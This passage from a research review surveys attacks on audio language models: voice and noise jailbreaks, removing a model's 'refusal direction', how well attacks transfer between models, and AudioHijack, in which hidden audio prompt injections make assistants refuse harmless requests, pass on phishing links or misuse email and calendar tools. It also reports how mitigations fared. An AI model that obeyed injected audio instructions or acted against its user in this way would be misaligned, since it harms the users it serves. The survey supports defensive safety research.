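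Changing the voice was the most successful attack, but a fictional frame achieved most of the same effect in about a sixth of the time. The voice attack had 20 tries, which helped, but waveform edits had just as many and succeeded half as often, so the number of tries can't be the whole explanation.

Peng and colleagues found a similar trade-off. In their tests, attacks with success rates above 60% generally took at least 100 seconds per request, while rates of around 40% were possible in about 10 seconds. But one of the attacks they call fast averages 88.9% success elsewhere in their results, so the boundary isn't firm. Neither set of timings covers the full time needed to optimise a sound, because Feng and colleagues tested no white-box attacks and Peng and colleagues timed the version of AdvWave that rewords requests. Chen and colleagues needed an average of 154 seconds on one graphics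 processor to optimise a sound. If the sound is universal, an attacker can then reuse it without optimising it again.

Peng and colleagues also tried two kinds of mitigation. Adding safety instructions to the prompt lowered the average success rate across all their attacks from 53.7% to 34.1% at best, but it also reduced the models' accuracy on harmless questions by up to 6.3%. Filtering the replies with a safety classifier lowered the rate to 35.7% at best and had little effect on accuracy. Neither did much against AdvWave, the strongest attack, which still succeeded on 75.9% of requests with the best instructions and 81.0% with the best filter. For requests that still got through the best filter, attackers needed 118.6% more rounds on average.

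### Do discrete audio tokens preserve refusals better?

Discrete tokens make an attack harder to optimise, because rounding each vector to a token blocks the gradient and the attacker has to work around that step. But developers used text for refusal training, so a model can learn to refuse a written request without learning to refuse the audio tokens for the same words. Luo and colleagues also point out that compressing sound into tokens may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety.

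The best evidence for discrete tokens comes from GLM-4-Voice, a 2024 model, but the published figures conflict. Peng and colleagues report a rate of harmful replies of 18.7% for typed requests and 19.5% for spoken ones, and they attribute the similarity partly to the model's input format. Another of their tables lists the rate for the same spoken requests as 26.4%. That figure would make the gap nearly eight points, larger than the gaps for DiVA, Freeze-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, which all use continuous features.

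Training seems to matter more than the format of the audio input. LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio both take continuous features from the same version of Whisper. When Peng and colleagues plotted the two models' internal states, LLaMA-Omni's states for harmless and harmful spoken requests formed a single cluster, while Qwen2-Audio's were separate. Such plots can distort distances, but LLaMA-Omni also gave harmful replies to spoken requests about eight times as often as Qwen2-Audio.

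Discrete tokens don't stop a determined attacker either. The white-box attack on SpeechGPT succeeded on 72.4% of requests. The rates for the two continuous models in the same test were higher, but the three models differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap is due to the input format.

### Does near-complete bypass carry over to sound?

The published rates don't form a ranking, because nearly everything about the tests differs.

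| Test | Models | What the attacker controlled | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, best inaudible attack | SALMONN-7B (2023) | Sound and typed request, with the weights known | Toxic reply | About 55% |
| Chen and colleagues, universal perturbation | Qwen-Audio (2023) | Whole recording, with the weights known | Harmful answer in any of ten tries | 100% |
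| Chen and colleagues, bystander | Eight models (2023–2024) | Sound after a stranger's question, with the weights known | One fixed sentence | Close to 100% on most models |
| Peng and colleagues, AdvWave | Twelve models | Wording only | Harmful answer in up to 30 rounds | 96.2% |
| Feng and colleagues, changes of voice | Ten models | Voice, accent, emotion and language | Unsafe answer in any of 20 tries | 45.8% |

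Results can differ widely even for closely related models. On SALMONN, Gupta and colleagues never exceeded 65% success, while Chen and colleagues reached 100%. Gupta's team used a general-purpose sound with typed prompts that the model had refused. Chen's team added noise to spoken requests and probably had only three requests left to test.

The two white-box tests of Qwen2-Audio are the easiest to compare. Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used different requests, attacks and judges, but both made a separate sound for each request. Their success rates were 82.9% and 83.6%, higher than the 74% for Llama 2 and 58% for Llama 3.1 in the stricter embedding-space tests. These results show that the limits of the reachable set need not protect a model that usually refuses. They can't show that sound is the more powerful route, because the models and the quality of the searches differed.

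The near-complete bypass achieved through embeddings partly carries over to sound. An attacker who knows the weights and can prepare a recording for each request gets past most of Qwen2-Audio's refusals. With one universal perturbation, the success rate falls to 32%. None of these teams ran both attacks on the same model with the same requests, so their results don't show how much control an attacker loses by using sound instead of embeddings. None of them optimised sound against Ultravox, Freeze-Omni or DiVA either, so the 83% comes from a model whose developers had retrained its backbone.

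## What do hostile sounds change inside the model?

An attacker who can't change a model's weights can still change its activations, the vectors that each layer computes from the input. Some researchers have located activations that refusals depend on in several audio models. Others have tested which parts of one successful audio attack are necessary for it to work. These two lines of research remain separate, so how a hostile sound stops a model from refusing is still partly guesswork.

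### Finding a refusal direction

The standard method comes from text models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tried it on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful requests, which it would normally refuse, and 128 harmless ones, which it would normally answer. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply, and subtracted one average from the other:

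*r* = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then *r* is (4, 0), and only the first number separates the two groups. Every layer gives its own candidate for *r*, and the team kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests.

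A difference between averages doesn't show that the model uses it. The two groups of requests might differ in phrasing, for instance, and the phrasing might have no effect on the reply. The team therefore removed the difference and watched what happened. Writing *r̂* for *r* scaled to length one, they replaced each activation *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*

This deletes the part of *x* that lies along *r* and keeps the rest, so (4, 3) becomes (0, 3) in the example. Removing the direction at every layer largely stopped the models from refusing the 100 harmful requests in a test set. Adding *r* to the activations had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, a 2024 model, then refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with a reply that the information could be dangerous.

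Hostile text can suppress the same direction. Arditi and colleagues tested 128 harmful requests on Qwen 1.8B, a small model from 2023, after appending a string of characters that stopped the model from refusing. The activations then lay no further along the refusal direction than they did for harmless requests, whereas a random string of the same length made little difference. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the harmful request, but their attention shifted to the hostile string when it was present. This is the clearest published account of how a hostile input switches off a refusal, though it covers only one string and one model.

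### Refusal and harm are separate

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what their direction means; it might represent refusal, harm or danger. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in text models. To tell the two apart, they gave models harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. According to the summary of the paper, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, even though the same push makes a model decline ordinary requests.

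An attack could therefore target either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal. *HARC* (2026) compares three jailbreaks for text models. A role-playing prompt called DAN lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, lowered both. With DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong once the model had begun its answer, but by then it was too late to stop it.

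Refusal also involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, so removing one direction may leave part of the mechanism in place. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model with any of them has much the same effect.

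### Where audio models depend on the direction

In September 2026 Foo and Lee applied the method to five audio models to find out whether the refusal of a spoken request depends on the audio parts or on the backbone. They used 588 harmful requests in 14 categories, read by a synthetic voice, and paired each with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, they paired a request for malware with one about how security teams contain it. In the main test they calculated the direction from ten categories and tried it on the other four, which contained 238 pairs.

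They measure refusal with a margin on the first token of the reply. The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the total probability of tokens that usually open a refusal to that of tokens that usually open an answer. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the average margin on the held-out harmful requests was 6.85, which corresponds to a refusal being about 940 times as likely as an answer. Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin to −0.25, which corresponds to an answer being slightly more likely than a refusal.

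| Site of removal in Qwen2.5-Omni (28 layers) | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Adapter output, one direction | −0.013 |
| Adapter output, 16 dimensions | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Random directions changed the margin by 0.02 at most, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the activations in general. Foo and Lee also recorded how far each request's activation lay along the layer-16 direction, removed that component, and then restored it using only the recorded number. This recovered 95% of the lost margin.

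The near-zero result at the adapter applies only to one direction, or a small set of directions, calculated from an average over the whole clip. When Foo and Lee blanked the encoder's output entirely, in a test on 16 clips, the margin fell by 4.7, so the model was using the audio. The harmfulness of a spoken request may depend on the order of its sounds, which an average would lose. Foo and Lee don't rule out that the model's audio parts contain mechanisms that are spread out, nonlinear or tied to particular moments, so their result doesn't suggest that hostile vectors in the adapter's output are harmless.

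The backbone also uses largely the same direction for text. Foo and Lee gave the backbone the same requests as text, calculated a direction from those activations, and removed it while the full model processed speech. This had 99% of the effect of removing the direction calculated from speech. The reverse test reached 73%. A frozen backbone's refusal mechanism can therefore also work for speech, provided the sound produces the right activations in the middle layers. *SARSteer*, a proposed defence, reports that steering methods built for text fail on audio, which seems to conflict with this finding. The tests may explain the difference, because removing a direction to weaken a refusal is a different task from adding one to create it.

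Audio may weaken a model's refusal signal even without an attack. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that non-text inputs shift a model's activations, which brings harmful and harmless requests closer together along the refusal direction. Attacks succeeded more often when the shift was larger, and undoing the shift improved safety. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) likewise reports that the refusal signal weakens in the middle layers of models that accept several kinds of input.

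### What the layer result leaves open

Foo and Lee found where the first token depends on the model's refusal computation, but they say they have not found where that computation happens. At layer 8, a simple measurement along the direction already separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet removing the direction there has almost no effect. Removing it from all of layers 8 to 15 cut the margin by 6.01. Later layers may rebuild the signal when only one layer loses it, but removing the direction at layer 15 alone also has a large effect, so this test can't show whether they do.

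The size of the main effect depends on the harmless requests chosen for comparison. Foo and Lee generated theirs from templates, while the harmful requests were phrased naturally, so the two sets also differed in style. With naturally phrased harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. They also calculated directions between pairs of harmless groups, which don't differ in harm, and one of these directions changed the margin by 1.89. They therefore describe the original direction as linked to refusal and don't claim that it represents harm. Layer 16 still mattered far more than layer 8 in every version. All the speech was synthetic, and nobody has repeated the test with human recordings.

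A change in the first token doesn't always change the reply. The table shows how often removing the direction turned a refusal into a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier.

| Model | Average margin before | Largest change at a main test layer | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
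| Ultravox v0.4.1 | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The figures for Audio Flamingo 3 are weaker evidence because Foo and Lee calculated and tested its direction on the same 41 requests. In the other models, the changes in margin were similar, but the outcomes ranged from 75% to 0%. This may be partly because some models start with larger margins. Ultravox starts at 13.12, so a loss of 7.69 still leaves it well on the side of refusing, and the same is true of DeSTA. However, the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs, so this subtraction is approximate.

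Ultravox and DeSTA are also the two models in the table with frozen backbones, but freezing may not explain their resistance. Both use Llama 3.1, which may refuse more firmly than the other backbones. Foo and Lee tested ordinary speech and intervened inside the model, so they did not test whether any hostile sound could push the activations the same way.

### One attack taken apart

*AdvWave-P* is an attack that adds quiet noise to a recording of a harmful request. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (October 2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues audited the attack on Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model. The attacker knew the model's weights, which stayed fixed, and made separate noise for each of 520 spoken requests. The noise raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 0.8% to 76.7%.

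A language model judged the replies, and judges make mistakes. To estimate how many, one of the researchers labelled 120 replies to attacked recordings without knowing which condition each came from. This person found 99 harmful replies, of which the judge had missed 13, or 13.1%. Of the 21 harmless replies, the judge had wrongly flagged 2, or 9.5%. If *p* is the true success rate, the judge should flag 86.9% of the real successes and 9.5% of the failures:

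0.869*p* + 0.095(1 − *p*) = 0.767

Solving this gives *p* ≈ 0.87. If 87 of every 100 attacks worked, the judge would correctly flag about 76 of them and wrongly flag one failed attack, for a total of 77. Because the sample was small, the plausible range is about 83% to 95%.

The correction holds only for the full attack. When Chen and colleagues removed part of the noise, the judge sometimes flagged as few as 5% of replies, which is below the 9.5% false-alarm rate, so the same formula would give a negative success rate. The judge evidently makes fewer false alarms on those replies, and the team left the figures uncorrected. Other checks lowered the headline number rather than raising it. On 50 requests, success was 64% under a stricter judge and 76% under the usual one. When the model's word selection included some randomness, success averaged 67%. The attack clearly defeats most of Qwen2-Audio's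 refusals, but the exact share depends on how success is measured.

### Does the attack live in one frequency band?

Chen and colleagues divided the noise into eight frequency bands, spaced to follow human hearing. They then removed one band of the noise at a time, left the speech unchanged, and attacked the model again.

| Band of noise removed | Share of the noise's energy | Success afterwards |
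|---|---|---|
| 0–344 Hz | 10.0% | 24% |
| 382–725 Hz | 8.9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 Hz | 7.2% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 Hz | 10.1% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 Hz | 10.5% | 11% |
| 2,554–3,640 Hz | 14.6% | 7% |
| 3,786–5,396 Hz | 14.7% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | 24.2% | 5% |

A band's apparent importance mostly reflects how much of the noise it contains. Removing the top band cuts success from 76.7% to 5%, but that band also holds nearly a quarter of the energy. Ranking the bands by energy gives almost the same order as ranking them by how much their removal reduces success. Only two pairs of neighbours trade places, for a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

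To separate the two, the team redrew the boundaries so that each of the eight bands held the same energy. Removing any one band then left the attack with a success rate between 7% and 16%, a much narrower range. The attack needed all parts of the spectrum, and no band mattered far more than the others. With 16 bands of roughly equal energy, removing a thin band near the top (7,520 to 7,960 Hz) weakened the attack most, leaving a 10% success rate. The team had no matched comparison for the 16-band test and treats the result as unresolved.

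The attack remained more effective in every band when the team deleted the same amount of energy in small pieces scattered across the noise instead of in one block. The difference was clearest at low frequencies. When the team turned the whole noise down until it had lost as much energy as one band, the attack still succeeded 75% to 79% of the time. But this altered the noise much less than cutting a band out, so it shows only that the attack still works when slightly quieter.

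The noise seems to work as a whole. Any one of its eight frequency bands, kept alone, succeeded at most 2% of the time. In a test on 50 requests, removing only the most important band cut success from 80% to 28%. The original noise depends on every band because the search that produced it used every band. An attacker who knows in advance that only part of the spectrum is available can search for new noise within that part. On 20 requests, new noise confined to a random half of the frequencies succeeded 86% of the time on average.

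### Why the association with depth isn't causal

In the audit, Chen and colleagues also measured how far deleting each band of the noise moved the activations at the audio positions, layer by layer through the backbone, and compared this with the drop in the attack's success. The correlation rose from 0.57 at the adapter's output to 0.88 at layer 30 of 32, but the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the jailbreak takes shape in the late layers.

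Each correlation uses only eight bands, and neighbouring layers give nearly the same result, so a smooth rise can appear by chance. The rise was not statistically significant when compared with artificial curves of the same smoothness (*p* = 0.18). A better analysis used the 399 requests on which the attack had worked and adjusted for the energy in each band. In that analysis, the association did strengthen with depth, from a coefficient of 0.63 at the adapter to 0.93 at layer 30.

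Even so, this association doesn't establish a cause, because deleting a band could change the activations and ruin the attack independently. To test this, the team copied activations from a successful attack, one layer at a time, into a run where the attack was missing a band. Copying them at the adapter's output restored the attack in 83% of cases, while copying them at any layer from 18 to 30 never restored it.

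That doesn't place the jailbreak in the early layers either, because by layer 18 the positions after the audio have already taken in information from the damaged version, and replacing the audio activations can't undo this. The test used only 12 requests, and copying activations for a less important band produced a similar pattern, so it doesn't establish where the jailbreak occurs.

### Hidden speech or steering?

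There are two main explanations of how hostile noise works. One is that the noise contains speech that the model recognizes but people don't hear, which makes the attack a hidden spoken jailbreak. The other is that the noise steers the model's activations away from refusal without conveying anything that could be written down.

The best evidence for hidden speech is still the hostile transcripts from the unconstrained attacks on SALMONN, a 2023 model. Gupta and colleagues found that the transcripts of weak attacks that started from silence never went beyond the single word "you", while those of attacks that started from random noise gained increasingly hostile words. But silence may be a poor starting point for any search. The team also optimised for hateful output, and hateful speech is an obvious way to prompt more of it. A sound optimised to obtain instructions for a crime might not take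 the form of speech.

Steering fits the inaudible attacks better, because they defeated some refusals even though their transcripts stayed correct. It also fits the text model whose refusal direction collapsed under an unreadable string, and the experiments in which random noise added to embeddings got past Llama 3.1's refusals. The frequency audit is further evidence for steering. People can understand speech over traditional telephone lines, which carry almost nothing above 3,400 Hz. If the noise in *AdvWave-P* were disguised ordinary speech, it should therefore survive the removal of everything above 5,600 Hz, but it didn't. This argument isn't conclusive, since words that only the encoder can detect may be more fragile than real ones.

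A third set of results fits neither explanation well. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, kept the words of 95 harmful requests fixed and changed only how a single synthetic speaker delivered them. The attacker needed no access to the weights. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 4 requests in a neutral voice, 38 in a panicked one, 35 in an angry one, 32 in fast speech and 28 in a whisper. With emotional wording added but the voice kept flat, it gave harmful answers to only 11.

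Any listener can hear panic in a voice, even when the words don't express it. Qian and Li found that activations along a refusal direction shifted from +0.42 for neutral speech to −0.31 for panicked speech and −0.18 for fast speech. This looks like steering, but they call the analysis exploratory and list several other possibilities. The model may treat distress as a reason to help, or safety training may have included little emotional speech. The first possibility would explain the effect of panic better than that of whispering.

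The two main explanations also overlap. Spoken words affect a reply only by changing activations, so hidden speech could lower the refusal signal just as wordless noise could. Entering the transcripts as text, which the SALMONN study did not do, would show whether the words alone are enough to produce the harmful reply. Measuring the refusal and harmfulness directions during the attack would then show whether the model no longer represented the request as harmful, or still did and answered anyway. Chen and colleagues list measuring the refusal direction as a possible next step for *AdvWave-P*.

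## Do these attacks work on other models and on deployed products?

Many companies keep the weights of their voice products private, so an attacker can't compute gradients for them. The attacker can instead prepare an attack on an open model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the product. Text jailbreaks often transfer, but attacks on continuous inputs seldom do unless the two models are closely related. Many audio products are related because their developers started from the same public encoder.

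### Shared data and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that whether an attack transfers to other models depends on where the attacker makes the change. A data-space attack changes input that every model takes in, such as the words of a prompt. A representation-space attack, such as a soft prompt, changes the vectors inside one model, and what each number in those vectors does depends on how that model was trained.

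They prove the point for a very simple kind of model, which turns an input *x* into a list of *H* numbers, φ(*x*), and combines them using weights *w*:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

Suppose model A represents an input as (3, 4) and has weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. Model B always stores A's numbers in reverse order, here (4, 3), and has weights (0, 1), so the two models give the same output for every input. An attacker who changes the input therefore affects both outputs equally. But if the attacker adds (1, 0) to the stored numbers, A's output rises to 4 while B's stays at 3, because B's weight on the first number is 0.

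In general, let *Q* be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Model B stores *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and has weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, so the two *Q*s cancel and its output equals A's. Adding a vector δ to the stored numbers changes A's output by *w* · δ and B's by *w* · *Q*δ. For a given length, the δ that does most harm to A points along *w*. The transfer ratio, which is the harm to B divided by the harm to A, is then

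*R* = (*w* · *Qw*) / ‖*w*‖²

*R* is the cosine of the angle between *w* and its rotated version. If *Q* is random, *R* behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length one in *H* dimensions. It is as likely to be negative as positive, so half of all attacks push B the wrong way. Its average absolute value is about √(2/(π*H*)).

For *H* = 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, that gives √(2/12,868) ≈ 0.012, so the attack has on average about 1.2% of its original effect, in either direction. The probability that *R* is at least *t* in size is at most 2 exp(−(*H* − 1)*t*²/2), which for *t* = 0.1 is less than three in a billion. Gupta and colleagues state at one point that the harm itself falls exponentially as *H* grows, but by their formula the harm falls only as 1/√*H*, and only the probability of a large ratio falls exponentially.

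A small ratio protects B only if the attacker's vectors are limited in size. In this simple model, a vector 80 times as long would make up for a ratio of 1.2%, if the sign was right. Embedding-space attacks often have no size limit, although very large changes to a real model's embeddings tend to make its replies unreadable.

### Where the random rotation is unrealistic

Real language models have many nonlinear layers, and two models trained separately don't compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. They also cite research suggesting that large models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, which would make attacks transfer more easily between them.

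The assumption is least accurate when one model is derived from another. A developer who fine-tunes a public model starts from its weights, so the new model stores information in nearly the same way and *Q* is close to no rotation.

A frozen backbone is the extreme case because it has the same weights as the public text model. Any sequence of input vectors that defeats the public model's refusals will also defeat those of a speech system built on it, if the attacker can deliver the vectors in the same prompt. Freezing therefore removes one obstacle to transfer, but an attacker who can supply only sound must still work through the encoder and adapter.

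### Soft prompts and images on other models

Gupta and colleagues tested their explanation on eight language models released between 2023 and 2025. They used three groups of models, with the same width within each group, because a vector of 4,096 numbers doesn't fit a model that takes vectors of 5,120. With white-box access to one model, they kept its weights fixed and searched for 80 vectors that would make it comply with harmful requests in general. They then placed the same vectors before requests to the other models in its group. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on how helpfully they answered harmful requests.

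The soft prompts mostly had no effect on the other models. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because the search was unstable and some soft prompts hardly worked even on the model they were made for.

A related test supports this explanation. The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three harmless or safety-related datasets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between them, and many worked as well on the other models as on the original target. The cosine similarity between two models' internal vectors for the same text, where 1 means the same direction, was above 0.9 for any two of these models and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

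The team also measured similarity with CKA, which ignores rotation. Some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99, nearly the same as the fine-tuned copies. These pairs seem to organise information similarly but along different axes, much as models A and B do.

The study began as an attempt to explain why jailbreak images made for one vision-language model seldom worked on another, which teams led by Rylan Schaeffer and Javier Rando had independently found in 2024. Optimising an image against eight models at once did not help. Gupta and colleagues had more success with text. Using 16 vision-language models from 2024, they optimised a string of characters against two at a time and tested it on the other 14. Its success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, and it seemed to work best on models that shared a language backbone with the two it was made for.

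The 16 models each use an adapter to turn images into input vectors, and no two models' adapters produced similar vectors for the same images. By the last layer, models with the same kind of backbone had similar vectors again. The team then optimised the adapter's output directly against the language model instead of changing the pixels, and these attacks did transfer. They call the results image jailbreaks but did not show that any picture could produce these vectors.

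Other researchers have made images that transfer to other models. According to Gupta and colleagues, those images carried recognisable meaning, were designed to produce toxic output in general, or were made for one particular request. Nobody has established which of these differences matters most.

### Which side does sound fall on?

Gupta and colleagues treat image attacks as representation-space attacks because the adapter turns pictures into vectors peculiar to one model, even though anyone can send the same image file to any system. A recording can be shared in the same way, so their distinction doesn't settle whether audio attacks work on other models. That probably depends on what makes a given sound effective.

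Spoken words belong on the data side. They mean the same thing to every system that understands speech, which is why reworded requests read by a synthetic voice could succeed on twelve different audio models without access to their weights. Optimised noise is closer to the representation side, because it exploits how a particular encoder responds to details that mean nothing to a listener.

Research on speech recognisers supports this view. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that noise made for one recogniser also disrupted another of the same family, raising its share of wrong words from 2% to as much as 19%. The noise had no useful effect on Whisper, which takes a spectrogram as input, while the others take the raw waveform. This noise was meant only to cause errors, and the paper cites earlier findings that noise designed to force a chosen transcript seldom transfers between real recognisers.

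Attacks transfer much better when the target is derived from the model that the attacker used. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) examined the case where a company fine-tunes a public speech recogniser and keeps the result private. The attacker knew the public model's weights, added almost inaudible noise to a recording, and never queried the private version. The average word error rate rose from 16.4 to 92.6 errors per 100 words across three languages and four recognisers, including two sizes of Whisper. The effect persisted when the developer had fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech. Again, the attacker wanted only errors, which are easier to cause than a particular reply.

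In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) conclude that audio attacks transfer poorly between models that combine audio with video. They tried to turn correct answers into wrong ones by changing only the soundtrack, leaving the video, question and model weights fixed. Noise made for VideoLLaMA2, a 2024 model, changed 10.3% of that model's correct answers, 4.6% of Qwen2.5-Omni's and 3.6% of Qwen3-Omni's. This is weak evidence of poor transfer because the noise rarely worked even on the model it was made for. Noise made for Qwen3-Omni was nearly as effective on Qwen2.5-Omni (3.8%) as on its own target (4.4%). The team's strongest attack changed up to 96% of VideoLLaMA2's answers, but the published test of whether changed answers carry over to other models used the weaker attack.

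Hussain and colleagues also measured how far the noise moved each encoder's output. Noise made for VideoLLaMA2's encoder lowered the similarity between the clean and altered outputs to 0.50 on that encoder, but never below 0.62 on the others. An attack made for one encoder is therefore weaker on a different one. That offers little protection if most products use the same encoder, and SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni and Ultravox all took theirs from Whisper.

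### Attacking only the encoder

In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) tested a grey-box attack on Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model. They used gradients from the encoder alone and kept all the weights fixed. For each of three short phrases, they made one universal perturbation and added it to recordings of other people speaking. An attempt succeeded if the model's transcript matched the chosen phrase.

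The success rates for the three phrases averaged 72.8%, 91.5% and 92.6% across three collections of unfamiliar recordings, with 1,000 clips from each. The lowest single result was 61.0%, for inserting a wake phrase into one-second clips. Random noise of the same strength never worked. The team describes the perturbations as subtle, but they could change each audio sample by up to 20 times as much as the noise that listeners failed to notice in the SALMONN experiments.

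Ziv and colleagues argue that such attacks threaten many products, because developers often pair a public encoder with a private language model. They tested only Qwen2-Audio, so the threat to other products is a prediction. Qwen2-Audio's encoder is a version of Whisper that its developers trained further, and the study didn't test whether noise made with the original Whisper would still work on this version.

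Forcing a transcript also gives less control than defeating a refusal. When the attack works, the backbone responds as though someone spoke the chosen phrase. If the phrase is a harmful request, a model that refuses such requests in ordinary speech should refuse it too. The danger is greater for commands that an assistant normally obeys, because the user might not notice that anyone gave one.

### Taking over an assistant

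Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the broadest test of that danger, an attack called AudioHijack, in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. The attacker is a third party who alters a recording, such as a song or a meeting, that someone else will give to an assistant. The attacker knows the model's weights but can't change them, and neither sees nor controls the user's instruction.

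The team tested 13 open models released between 2023 and 2025, trying to make them claim they couldn't process audio, refuse harmless requests, repeat false information, pass on a phishing link, adopt a persona, or misuse software tools. Average success rates for each kind of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96% on instructions the team had not used when making the recordings. Measurements of sound quality suggest that the altered recordings sounded much like the originals with some natural echo, but these measurements are an imperfect guide to what a person would notice.

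The type of audio input made less difference than earlier work on discrete tokens might suggest. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which take discrete tokens as input, were about as vulnerable as the models with continuous input. SpeechGPT, a 2023 model, was the exception, with success rates between 15% and 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 for the other two. That is about 10 bits per token compared with 14, so vocabulary size may not be the whole explanation.

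An attacker who controls only part of a long recording can still succeed. In tests on the smallest model, Gemma 3n, altering 15 seconds of a one-minute recording produced the behaviour the attacker wanted 97% of the time. In a ten-minute recording, altering 15 seconds worked 58% of the time and altering 30 seconds worked 89% of the time.

#### What happened to the frozen backbone?

Of the 13 models, Ultravox most clearly has a frozen backbone. SALMONN is borderline because of its LoRA modules, and Phi-4-Multimodal has a similar design. Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni don't have frozen backbones. Chen and colleagues don't divide their results by whether the backbone is frozen.

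Researchers gave Ultravox, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini the ability to search the web, download files, list calendar entries and send email. Across five tests of tool misuse, hostile recordings made Ultravox carry out the attacker's chosen action 86% to 100% of the time. The rates were 78% to 92% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% to 96% for Voxtral Mini. Sound alone can control what a frozen language model does, at least when the attacker has white-box access to the whole system.

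These results don't measure whether Ultravox still refuses dangerous requests. Redirecting an assistant differs from defeating a refusal, because searching the web or sending an email is a normal task that no developer would train it to refuse. The task is harmful because the user never asked for it. A model could refuse every dangerous request, spoken or typed, and still send a stranger the user's calendar. One of the attacks aimed to make the model refuse.

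Some models' ordinary behavior helped limit the attacks. Voxtral Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending an email, which reduced the success rate of the attack that combined the calendar with email to 59%. VITA-Audio and LLaMA-Omni sometimes corrected the false information they had just given.

### Commercial agents

Chen and colleagues then tried recordings made on their own computers against three commercially hosted models, Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft Azure and Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small from Mistral AI. They used only recordings that had already worked locally, 50 for each kind of misbehaviour, so the rates measure how often a successful attack carried over.

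| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't process audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Repeats false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The results for Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini involve little transfer between models, because the attacker had the public version of each. The targets differed from those versions mainly in the software around the model, including a format for describing tools that the attacker did not know. These differences made about four in ten tool attacks fail on Phi-4-Multimodal.

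The team attacked Voxtral Small with recordings made on Voxtral Mini, which has the same kind of audio encoder but a different and much smaller language backbone. The attacks worked on Voxtral Small 37% to 65% of the time, except when the reply had to contain an exact web link. This is the best evidence so far that sharing an encoder helps an attack reach a different backbone. But it covers only one pair of models, both from the same company, and similar training may have made them more alike in other ways.

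The unauthorised actions took place in an artificial setting, where Chen and colleagues supplied the tools and used placeholder addresses. They did not attack phones, smart speakers or finished consumer apps. They also say that the attacks still transfer poorly between model families. An attacker would probably have more trouble with a product whose developers have released no related model. Chen and colleagues disclosed the weaknesses to Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure and sent them examples of the attacks.

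### Mitigations tested against the takeover

The simplest mitigation was a warning in the prompt, with examples of normal and hijacked replies. On Voxtral Mini, it lowered the attacks' success rates by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's instruction caught 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings. This check almost never caught needless refusals or false claims that the model could not hear, perhaps because these replies look like honest answers to the user.

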